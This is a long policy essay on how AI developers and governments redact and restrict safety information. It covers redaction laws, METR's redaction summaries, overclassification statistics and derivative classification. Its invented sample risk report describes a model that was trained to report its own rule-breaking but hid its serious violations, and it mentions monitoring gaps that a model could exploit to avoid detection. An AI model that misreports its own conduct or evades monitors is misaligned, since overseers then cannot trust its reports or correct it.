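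Sometimes, though, the existence of a result is itself sensitive. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can do something that specialists thought was years away. If the developer disclosed that it had withheld "a result on autonomous chip design", competitors would learn most of what they wanted to know. The government's answer dates from the 1970s, when the Central Intelligence Agency refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Under Executive Order 13526, agencies may still respond this way if the existence of the records is itself classified.

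Such a refusal works only if an organisation uses it consistently. METR warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If they deny having access to two companies' new models but decline to comment on a third company's, the listener can guess that they have access to that one. Redaction notices can leak information in the same way. If a developer's reports always include the sentence "we have withheld no results", readers will notice when a report omits it and can guess that something was withheld.

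A developer has a few ways to keep a result's existence secret while leaving some room for challenge. It can describe the result more broadly, for example as "one result on engineering ability", if enough other results would fit that description. It can hide the result's existence briefly and then publish an ordinary notice. It can also tell someone outside the company who is free to object. As a precedent, US law requires the Defense Department to report to congressional committees on special access programmes, which are secret defence programmes with extra restrictions. For the most sensitive ones, it may tell only the committees' senior members. An AI developer could similarly tell its evaluator about any result whose existence it was hiding. This would be a much weaker check than public criticism, but without it, only people with an interest in keeping the secret would know about the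 result.

### What the law requires of a developer that redacts

California has the most developed redaction rules in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a transparency report with each new model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

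*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts something to describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. In most cases, then, developers must say that they withheld something, unless the description would itself cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

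New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed those changes on March 27, 2026. They bring the law closer to California's and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law permits redactions on nearly the same grounds as California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Every three months, large developers will also have to send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The department will get a new office with power to write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office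 might eventually clarify when a redaction is "necessary".

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets the regulator see much more than the public. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, normally without redactions. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove material whose release would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. In California, by contrast, the developer keeps the full text, and no official routinely compares it with the published version.

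All of these rules apply to documents that a developer has to produce. They reveal some of what developers remove from those documents, but do little to reveal what was never included. If a safety experiment fails and nobody mentions it in a framework or a risk report, for example, nothing has been redacted, so the developer has no duty to publish a notice.

### The trade-secret objection

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined four state bills as they stood in September 2025, including California's and New York's, and argued that exceptions for trade secrets could defeat the purpose of AI transparency laws. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and it has commercial value because competitors don't know it. That could cover testing procedures, computing resources, research ideas and "knowledge of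 what does not work". Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability might qualify.

Hattingh expected two problems. A developer might redact a genuine trade secret that the public needs in order to understand a risk. For example, if competitors could copy a new testing method once they learned its basic idea, the developer might lawfully remove the whole description of its tests. A developer might also claim trade-secret protection for material that would not qualify in court, knowing that no one was likely to check. The bills required companies to justify their redactions but did not define a sufficient justification. In three of the four states, officials could ask for the unredacted document but did not have to. California's bill had no such provision.

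The main reply is that companies often have real secrets to protect. A company that had to publish its best testing methods might invest less in them or write vaguer reports. The laws allow only "necessary" redactions, and a company that has to describe each one gives critics a description they can challenge. Outside evaluators can also read material that the public cannot. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defended its arrangement with METR partly on this ground. It said that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", and that it gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything.

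This reply makes a convincing case for an exception, but not for letting the company alone decide when it applies. Hattingh accepts that companies have valuable secrets and proposes two changes. First, developers could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it for security reasons. Second, developers would submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could dispute them after hearing the company's side. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge companies' secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

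Hattingh thought states should add the public-interest limit early, because American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution restricts the government's power to take property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a protected interest in pesticide data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency while the government was promising secrecy, but not in data it submitted after a new law allowed disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists without any explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let the companies keep them secret. If AI companies get used to withholding whatever they call a trade secret, a later law that requires more disclosure may be harder to defend. California enacted SB 53 without the public-interest limit Hattingh proposed.

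### METR's redaction summaries

The laws rely on the developer to describe its own redactions, but METR has been developing a way for the evaluator to describe them. An early version was informal. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked what had been redacted. Lucas Sato replied that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers learned what kind of material was missing and how much it mattered, without seeing anything sensitive.

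METR later put such statements at the top of its reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and other non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

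The report describes the limits of that statement. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. The terms also let a company withdraw silently before approving any of its information for publication. This is an example of deep secrecy, because readers would not have known that the company had taken part. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, so it offered this option and set a fairly high bar for pushing back on redactions.

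By autumn 2026 the terms had become stronger, though not for every review. Under its October 2026 approach to working with companies, METR has the right to disclose whether a developer used its power to redact, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR applied this rule in November to its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove, but METR stated that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which included a similar statement about redactions.

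A review from a few weeks earlier was done under the older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed, so a right to describe redactions is much less useful to an evaluator with no right to publish.

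METR's rule improves on an ordinary redaction notice because it covers whether a conclusion depends on the redacted material. Readers can't tell this from the number of redactions, since a single one might remove the only evidence for a conclusion and a hundred might leave it intact. An evaluator who has read the full text can tell, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what counts as "significantly".

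### A sample risk report

This example shows how a developer might apply these ideas. An imaginary company publishes a risk report on December 1, 2026, and has to decide what to do with five items. The figures are invented.

| Item | Who sees it in full | What the public sees | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result of a dangerous-biology test | Everyone | Everything | None needed |
| The test's questions | Named staff, a government testing agency, one evaluator | Topics, scoring method and error rate | December 1, 2027 |
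| Internal measure of how much AI speeds up research | Senior research staff, one evaluator | A range, and the threshold it has to stay below | June 1, 2027 |
| Layout of internal monitoring | Security staff, one evaluator | The general layout, without the settings or current gaps | March 1, 2027 |
| A safety method that failed | Everyone | Everything | None needed |

In the main result, the model answered 62% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 48% for a group of specialists. The company publishes this result because the rest of the report is hard to judge without it. It also publishes the number of questions and how the specialists took the test, since the scores mean little without them. An attacker learns that the model knows a lot of biology, which anyone with access could find out.

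The questions are different, because some contain steps that would help an attacker, and publication would spoil the test. The company publishes this notice in their place:

> We have left out all 180 questions and the model's answers. Some of this material would help a reader make a biological weapon, and future models could learn the answers in training if we published them. Appendix B gives the topics, the scoring method and the share of faulty questions that two outside biologists found. A government testing agency and our evaluator have the full set. Our conclusion about biological risk depends on these questions, and the evaluator gives its opinion of them in Appendix C. Our head of biosecurity made this decision and will review it by December 1, 2027.

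The internal measure of research speed-up is harder to handle because the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold it. The notice gives both:

> We have left out our exact estimate of how much AI speeds up our research, and the task-by-task data behind it. The data could help other developers automate the same work, which would leave less time for safety research. We would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing it. The estimate is between 1.5 and 2.5 times, and our safety policy requires further measures at 3 times. Our conclusion that we are below this threshold depends on the withheld data. Our evaluator has read the data and may publish its own conclusion. Our chief scientist made this decision and will review it by June 1, 2027.

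The range works here because all of it is below the threshold. If it ran from 2 to 4, readers could not tell whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and the company would have to publish a narrower range or more of the evidence.

For monitoring, the company publishes the general layout: what share of its AI agents' activity it monitors, which alerts go to a person, and how quickly someone responds. Outsiders need this to judge whether the system could catch a misbehaving model, and it gives a thief little practical help. The company withholds the settings and the current gaps:

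> We have left out the monitor's instructions, the settings that trigger an alert, and the details of two gaps in coverage. A thief, or a model trying to avoid detection, could use them. Our published coverage figure of 94% counts activity in both gaps as unmonitored. Our conclusion depends on our view that the gaps are minor, and our evaluator has tested that view. We will describe each gap publicly once we close it. Our head of security decided what to leave out and will review that decision by March 1, 2027.

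The failed safety method was an attempt to train the model to report its own rule-breaking. The model learned to report trivial violations and stay silent about serious ones. The company publishes the whole experiment so that other developers could avoid a safeguard that gives false reassurance. An attacker gains almost nothing from the details, because the method never protected any public model. The company publishes even though it would prefer not to advertise the failure and might be able to call it a trade secret, since a competitor that doesn't know about it may waste months on the same idea. If the method were still in use, the company would have a reason to wait until it had installed a replacement.

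At the front of the report, the company adds a summary in METR's style:

> This report contains three sets of redactions, each with a notice. Our conclusions about biology, research speed-up and monitoring depend partly on material we have left out. If the existence of a result is too sensitive to mention, we tell our evaluator about the result, and the evaluator may object.

The company includes the last sentence in every report it publishes, whether or not it is hiding such a result, so that readers can't infer anything from the sentence's presence.

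## How often secrecy goes too far

A developer can publish a notice for every redaction, with a reason and a review date, and still withhold far more than it should. Critics of US government secrecy often say that 50 to 90% of classified information should not be classified. Those figures are the opinions of a few experienced people, not counts of documents. Inspections and appeals do produce counts, but not of the share of information that is wrongly classified. The evidence is good that agencies restrict too much, but it doesn't establish by how much. There is less evidence about AI companies.

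### What counts as too much

Over-withholding means restricting information more tightly, or for longer, than the harm from its release justifies. A developer can do this in three ways:

- It restricts something it should have published, such as a failed experiment that would help nobody do harm.
- It chooses too narrow an audience, for example by hiding a weakness in a common safeguard from other developers' safety teams, who could fix it.
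- It keeps a restriction for too long, such as one on the details of a security gap that it closed a year ago.

Marking errors are a separate problem from over-withholding, though some cause it. If an analyst draws on several secret sources and forgets to list them, the new document breaks the rules but may still need to be secret. A wrong end date, however, can keep a document secret for years longer than the rules allow.

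Published figures often blur these distinctions. Suppose reviewers draw 100 restricted documents at random and decide that 10 never needed any restriction, 15 are restricted at too high a level, and 25 needed protection at first but should be public by now. Another 20 have only marking errors. A critic could truthfully say that 10% of the documents should never have been secret, that 50% are over-restricted, or that 70% have something wrong with them.

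### Where the figures of 50 to 90% come from

The lower end of the range comes from a hearing on overclassification that a U.S. House subcommittee held on August 24, 2004, shortly after the 9/11 Commission called for agencies to share more information. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, asked each witness whether the government overclassified closer to 10% of its secrets or closer to 90%.

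Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said he didn't know how much information was overclassified. Carol Haave, the deputy undersecretary of defense for counterintelligence and security, said she didn't know either. When Shays told her that she knew more than most, she said that overclassification was extensive. He pressed her again, and she replied, "How about if I say 50/50?" Aftergood's newsletter, Secrecy News (2004), reported in a headline that, according to an official, half of all secrets were improperly classified.

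J. William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), gave a more careful answer. He said agencies were increasingly classifying information that the rules made ineligible, but he didn't estimate how much. His figure of "over 50 percent" was for information that might well meet the criteria, but that he thought officials should leave unclassified because secrecy did more harm than good. The figure is therefore an estimate of poor judgement rather than rule-breaking. He based it on more than 30 years in security work and on the cases he saw as executive secretary of ISCAP, the panel that hears declassification appeals.

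The higher figures were also personal judgements. Blanton (2005), in a statement to the same subcommittee on behalf of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, listed the best-known estimates and who had given them. With Shays's own answer added, the main ones are:

| Who gave it | Share overclassified | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Carol Haave, Defense Department | "50/50" | An answer under pressure, after saying she didn't know |
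| J. William Leonard, ISOO | Over 50% | His career in security and the appeals he saw |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission | 75% | The classified material he had read |
| Rodney McDaniel, National Security Council official under President Reagan | 90% | His view that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets |
| Christopher Shays, congressman | Closer to 90% than 10% | Military briefings he had attended |

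McDaniel's remark reached a wider audience through the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress had set up to study government secrecy. Kean was talking about what he had read as head of a terrorism inquiry, which was not a typical selection.

William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, said at the 2004 hearing that the rate of overclassification depended on the subject and on when one asked. Officials classified weapons technology mostly correctly at first, but then kept it secret for too long. Shays asked whether that meant 10% or less was overclassified at the start and closer to 90% over time, and Crowell agreed. For intelligence sources and methods, he thought officials were right about 80% of the time at first, but again failed to declassify later. He thought they overclassified the conclusions of intelligence analysis "quite heavily", because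 they feared exposing a source even when the conclusion alone would not. On his account, both the low and high estimates could be true of the same documents at different ages.

Later versions dropped such qualifications. According to a statement to Congress republished by the legal web journal LLRX, Haave conceded that about half of classification decisions were unnecessary. At a 2016 congressional hearing, Representative Jason Chaffetz said that by various estimates 50 to 90% of classified material was "not properly labeled". That wording could cover anything from a needless secret to a missing date, and none of the original estimates were about labels.

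The estimates still have some value because they show that people with wide access, from both parties and over several decades, agreed that overclassification is common. The percentages themselves add almost nothing to that. Haave spoke for a department that classifies a great deal and had every reason to defend its record, so her admission that the problem was extensive is stronger evidence than her number. Leonard oversaw the whole classification system.

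### What inspectors counted

The Information Security Oversight Office reported that its inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing source list in a document that cited "multiple sources". Inspectors also found mistakes in the classification authority block, which records who classified a document, the basis for the classification and how long it lasts.

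Overclassified documents could make up much of the 34% or hardly any of it. The inspectors checked whether each document's level was too high or too low, but the office published no separate result for that check. The documents with wrong end dates are the most likely to be overclassified, though a wrong date can also be too early.

The sample also has limits. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and inspectors had trouble finding documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards. Inspectors can also confirm that a marking matches its source document or classification guide without learning whether the information should have been marked that way.

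The emails are also a reason to be careful with another popular kind of evidence, the number of classification decisions each year. In the ISOO figures Blanton gives, new decisions rose from 3.6 million in 1995 to 11.2 million in 2000. The number of real secrets probably didn't triple in those five peaceful years. But the amount of writing may have grown enormously as offices moved to email, and each new message that repeats an old secret can count as another decision. A rising total therefore shows that more documents are marked classified, but not what share of them should be.

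### What happened on appeal

Appeals come closer to testing whether a restriction is justified, because ISCAP's members can read the full document that an agency has refused to declassify. In fiscal 2024, the panel decided 14 such appeals, covering 33 documents.

| Decision | Documents | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 | 32% |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 | 59% |
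| Kept classified | 7 | 38 | 9% |

The panel released at least part of 26 of the 33 documents (79%). But fully released documents averaged 7 pages and partly released ones 43, so most of the pages were in documents from which the panel still withheld something. The totals don't show how much text it withheld from them, because a partly released page might have lost one name or nearly everything.

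People had requested these documents, been refused, appealed and then waited, in some cases about a decade, in a queue of roughly 1,200 appeals. The documents are therefore not a random sample of government secrets. The release rate could be too high because requesters may choose documents they expect to be released, or too low because agencies have usually released the easiest material before a case gets that far. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

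The appeals are also better evidence of restrictions that last too long than of bad first decisions. One of the 2024 cases concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and another concerned military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The officials who classified those papers may have been right to do so at the time. The panel had to decide only whether the papers still needed protection.

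Even so, this is the best evidence available. In 2004 Leonard testified that the panel overruled agencies, in whole or in part, "60-some-odd percent of the time". Twenty years later it was still releasing most of what it reviewed. Its members represent the Defense, State and Justice Departments, among others, so they presumably share the agencies' concern for national security. Yet when officials with no stake in a particular secret review it, they often disagree with the agency that kept it.

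### Why officials restrict too much

As described earlier, an official who wrongly releases a document is easier to blame than one who wrongly restricts it, and the law widens this difference. Goitein (2023), testifying to the Senate for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that failing to protect sensitive information carries harsh penalties, while classifying information wrongly has never had serious consequences. The executive order's sanctions for overclassification have therefore posed little threat in practice.

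The law professor Oona Hathaway, who worked in the Defense Department's legal office in 2014 and 2015, extends this argument in *Secrecy's End* (2021). More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2019, and many of them decide how to mark a document in a split second, as a small part of their jobs. The safe choice is to classify it, and at the higher level. The results can be silly. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency and then the CIA, once complained of receiving a "merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret.

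Training is supposed to discourage overclassification, but ISOO's inspections in 2024 suggest that agencies do not take it very seriously. One agency's course for people who mark documents left out some of the required material on when classification is forbidden. The rules require agencies to cut off access for staff who miss their training, but only one agency was actively doing so.

Some officials classify too much for less innocent reasons. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case for secrecy over the Pentagon Papers in 1971, wrote in 1989 that there was "massive overclassification" and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassing the government. Secrets also give their owners status. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired the 1990s commission on secrecy, described agencies hoarding secrets as assets and trading them with one another.

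Haave disagreed about motives. She told the 2004 hearing that the military overclassified out of caution and not "for the purpose of wanting to hide anything". Details of an operation may deserve protection while it is under way, and people then forget to lift the restriction. Caution probably explains more of the routine cases, such as Hayden's Christmas greeting, while embarrassment matters most in the few cases the public would care about. An agency could therefore greatly reduce routine overclassification and still hide its worst failures.

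These incentives are strong, but they can change. The witnesses in 2004 mostly agreed that the head of an agency shapes its attitude toward secrecy. Aftergood's example was Hazel O'Leary, who as energy secretary in the 1990s made openness a priority and got a great deal declassified despite resistance from her own department.

### Is some overclassification a fair price?

A defender of the system could accept all of this and reply that officials are right to be overcautious, because a needless restriction does a little harm and releasing a dangerous document can do an enormous amount. Suppose these harms are 1 unit and 1,000 units. An official who sees a 1% chance that a document is dangerous should restrict it, since the expected harm is 10 units from releasing it and about 1 from restricting it. If the official has judged the odds correctly, 99 of every 100 documents restricted for this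 reason will be harmless. Critics would report an overclassification rate of 99%, although every decision was correct when the official made it.

This is a good reason not to judge restrictions by hindsight alone, for example by only counting how many secrets proved harmless. The reviewer also needs to know how likely and how bad the harm looked at the time, and whether the restriction should have ended once the danger became clearer.

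But the argument has several weaknesses as a defence of the present system. It conflicts with US rules for ordinary cases, under which officials who have significant doubt should leave information unclassified. It also assumes that each restriction does a small, separate harm, but Hathaway argues that needless secrets make the real ones less safe. Staff who see trivial documents marked Top Secret take the marking less seriously, and the government spreads its effort over millions of documents instead of concentrating on those that matter. This claim is hard to test but plausible, and campaigners are not the only people who make it. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, described overclassification as a national security problem at a Senate hearing, according to the National Security Archive's *DNI Haines Reiterates that Overclassification is a National Security Threat*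 (2022).

Secrecy can cause rare disasters as well as prevent them, so a calculation that counts disasters only as a risk of release is clearly wrong. The 9/11 Commission concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification" and obstruct the sharing needed to fight terrorism, as The Washington Times (2004) reported. Agencies had held separate pieces of information about the plot. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much and gained little from sharing the right thing, so the commission recommended incentives for sharing, according to Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004). Overclassification was only one of the barriers, along with legal limits, poor management and failures to pass on messages, and nobody can say that fewer secrets would have stopped the attacks.

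Shays gave a smaller example that more closely resembles AI safety research. In 1991 he learned of a classified study that found that 40% of the military's chemical protection masks leaked. The Army disputed the result, and the argument lasted six years. Secrecy had a real purpose, since an enemy could exploit the weakness. But soldiers wore the masks without knowing that they might not work, and Shays could not tell them. A developer that hides evidence of a weak safeguard may leave its customers in the same position.

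For an AI developer, the argument for extra caution about publishing depends on the finding. It is persuasive for a method of making a weapon, where one release could be catastrophic and few people need the details for protection. But it is weak for a failed safety method, because the worst outcome may be that someone else relies on the method without knowing it failed.

### Which of these incentives AI companies share

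Like government officials, reviewers at AI companies are blamed more for releasing too much than for withholding too much, and companies are probably no more likely than agencies to punish managers for excessive secrecy. Companies may have even more reason to avoid embarrassment, because a safety failure that would make an agency look bad can drive a company's customers to a competitor.

Researchers who want to publish resist secrecy, and they can move to a rival that lets them publish. But when a result shows that the company's product is unsafe, nearly everyone else at the company may want to keep it quiet.

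The best-known account of such a conflict concerns Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publication harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers that DeepMind considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers needed more approvals. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. That paper, which Google researchers released in 2017, introduced the design that OpenAI and others used to build their language models.

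DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers altogether. These included comparisons with competitors that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The company also held back some research on the weaknesses of other developers' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* gives OpenAI's models as an example.

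DeepMind answered that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to ITdaily, the change began when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, in 2023. Some researchers were unhappy enough to leave. One said that being unable to publish was "a career killer".

If the account is right, some of these restrictions are easier to justify than others. Delaying a commercially valuable technique for six months is an ordinary business decision, and the delay is far shorter than the government's default of ten years. Delaying a safety method for six months requires a better reason, because models can change a great deal in that time. Blocking a paper because it makes Gemini look weak is a clear case of over-withholding, since publication would harm only the company's reputation. Research on a flaw in a rival's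 model might justify a short delay while the rival fixes it, but fear of seeming hostile is not a good reason to suppress the research.

The account relies on a small number of mostly anonymous scientists. Some had left in frustration, and people with no complaint are less likely to contact a newspaper. The account gives no total for the papers delayed or blocked. It covers AI research in general, and many of the affected papers may have had little to do with safety.

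### What has changed since 2025

Google DeepMind continues to publish. By the end of November 2026, its *Publications* page listed 269 works, including one from September on hidden flaws that an attacker could build into a model's design to steal other users' data. The company calls the list a selection, so it shows neither total output nor what reviewers turned down.

Later complaints have been about timing and about what staff may say. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind in August 2025 of breaking its safety commitments over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. A late report has some of the same effects as a temporary restriction, because people use the model before outsiders can read about its risks. But a report may be late because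 of slow writing or a rushed launch, so lateness is weaker evidence that a company decided to withhold information.

In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that some DeepMind employees in Britain had contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over Google's military work and decided to speak publicly despite the clause. Dozens of colleagues joined an internal discussion about it.

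Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and it has removed the lifetime ban from new contracts. A spokesperson told the *Post*, "We’ve always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Staff wanted the company to change the old contracts too. One told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

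Such a clause bans only unfavourable statements, even when they reveal nothing secret, whereas a confidentiality agreement covers particular information whether it makes the company look good or bad. The ban is close to the opposite of the US rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but an employee has to work out in advance whether a court would protect theirs. Many will prefer to say nothing, even if Google never enforces the clause.

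### The missing figure for AI companies

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI companies withhold too much. The accounts of DeepMind give examples but no total. The closest available figure comes from METR, which said that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in its October 2026 assessment. Readers cannot tell from this how much of that evidence Anthropic should have released. Government figures are no substitute, because government secrets are older, government staff face different penalties, and the government has no reliable rate of excessive secrecy either.

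A company could measure its own rate of overclassification more easily than the government can, because it has fewer documents and they are recent enough for the people who restricted them to explain why. Reviewers could draw a random sample of restricted findings and judge whether each one needed any restriction, could have been shared with a wider group, and should be public by now. They should record separately whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If they drew 200 findings and judged that 60 should be public by now, the estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which would be better than any figure the government has published on overclassification.

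The sample would still miss some of the problem. A researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper, and a team may not run an experiment whose result it could not publish. Neither leaves a restricted document to review, so the company would have to ask researchers in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to write.

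## How one decision to restrict spreads to other documents

Most of a company's restricted documents probably don't reflect a separate decision to restrict them. Someone restricted a number or a method, and colleagues repeated it in memos, slides and reports, which then became restricted too. This is called derivative classification, and it produces nearly all of the US government's newly classified documents. If the original decision was wrong, every document that repeats the information is restricted for the same mistaken reason.

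### From a decision to a guide to a document

In the US system, a restriction spreads in four steps:

1. An official with original classification authority decides that a piece of information needs protection, and sets a level, a reason and an end date.
2. The agency adds the decision to a classification guide.
3. Someone writing a new document looks the information up in the guide, or copies the markings from an older document that contains it.
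4. Other people use the new document as a source and copy its markings in turn.

Under *Subpart B—Classification* of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a guide must list the restrictions, the reasons for them, the official responsible and a contact for questions.

A new document that draws on classified sources takes the highest level of anything in it and the longest duration of any of its sources. If a writer combines a fact that is Secret until 2030 with one that is Confidential until 2040, the document is Secret until 2040, although neither fact needs that much protection. If a source has no end date, the writer counts 25 years from the source's date.

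Under eCFR's *Subpart C—Identification and Markings*, the reason for the restriction does not carry over to the new document. Someone reading a copy of a copy can see its level and end date, but has to trace it back to the original decision or the guide to learn why it was restricted.

### How many people start and extend these chains

In fiscal 2024, 19 agencies reported having a total of 1,661 officials with original classification authority, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). At one agency, none of the four officials with this authority had used it in nearly 15 years.

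Almost any of the roughly four million people with security clearances may mark documents derivatively, while far fewer may make original decisions. In fiscal 2017, the last year with published figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions and staff made more than 49 million derivative ones, according to Hathaway. That is more than 800 for each original decision.

These totals are rough estimates. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the State Department's count left out documents from the Secretary of State's own office, and that nobody had validated the estimates. ISOO's acting director replied that an actual count was "not feasible". Agencies took samples and extrapolated, mostly without trained statisticians. The count of derivative decisions rose from 23.2 million in fiscal 2008 to 54.7 million in 2009, largely because ISOO had told agencies to count decisions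 wherever they occurred, not only in finished documents. But even if the 2017 figure were ten times too high, derivative decisions would still outnumber original ones by more than 80 to one.

ISOO then stopped publishing the counts. In ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, its director, Mark Bradley, explained that he had looked at agencies' data and concluded that the office needed more uniform and accurate methods, suited to digital work. He expected the change to take several years. ISOO's report for fiscal 2024 still did not include the counts.

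Bradley's explanation is plausible, given the problems at the State Department. But the 2018 report also omitted figures that were easier to collect, including the number of formal challenges to classification, as Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out. Losing those figures may matter more, because a successful challenge identifies a specific mistake.

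### Where the chain fails

In fiscal 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. All but one were deficient in some way:

- Three gave no specific reasons for classification, or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.
- Two did not list the appropriate official or had no signature.
- Two did not give a level for each piece of information.
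- One did not properly specify when protection should end.

Nine guides are a small sample, and a missing signature may do little harm. A guide that leaves the decision to its users is a more serious problem, because they usually have little time and face less risk from restricting too much than too little.

One agency's classification guide met the rules, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew it existed. They presumably copied markings from older documents or relied on habit.

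Copied markings are hard to check when a document doesn't list its sources, because readers can't easily tell which earlier decision justified the restriction. Missing source lists were the most common fault in ISOO's 2024 inspections. Hathaway notes that in 2016 the most common fault was missing marks on individual paragraphs, without which a later writer can't tell which parts of a document are safe to reuse.

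When Hathaway worked at the Pentagon, she saw that one Top Secret sentence in a ten-page legal memo made the whole memo Top Secret. Staff used separate computer systems for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, and moving a document to a lower system was nearly impossible. Some officials also chose a high classification level because busy colleagues were more likely to read messages on the classified systems, which had less junk mail.

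She argues that this drift is built into the system, and cites a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard La Padula developed in the 1970s for computers with several levels of security. In the model, users cannot read information above their clearance or move information from a higher level to a lower one. Information can therefore only move up, and in the model everything drifted to the highest level. An approved way of moving harmless material back down would change this, but better training would not. Paragraph marks make it much easier to move such material down.

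### What limits the spread

US rules require a separate classification mark on every paragraph, title, table and bullet point. A Secret bullet point raises the whole document to Secret, but not the paragraph above it, so a later writer can reuse that paragraph without marking it Secret. Agencies can ask the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) for a temporary exemption from marking paragraphs, but the work of marking them is not normally a good enough reason. A document with such an exemption must carry a warning that nobody may use it as a source for marking other documents.

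A source list lets readers check a restriction against the original decision and can help an organisation find copies when the restriction ends. An agency's decision to release information does not spread to new documents automatically the way its restrictions do. According to ISOO, agencies sometimes do not know what they have already declassified and later withhold the same information again.

The rule on end dates is less helpful, since one source with a late end date delays the release of the whole document. A company could instead give each paragraph its own end date, so that staff could release most of a document on time even if one paragraph had to wait.

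People with access to classified information can also challenge its status. They only have to ask in writing why it is classified, and the agency should answer within 60 days. If it takes more than 120 days, they can go to the government's appeals panel. In fiscal 2017 they made 721 formal challenges, or about one for every 68,000 derivative decisions that year. Only 8% succeeded, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

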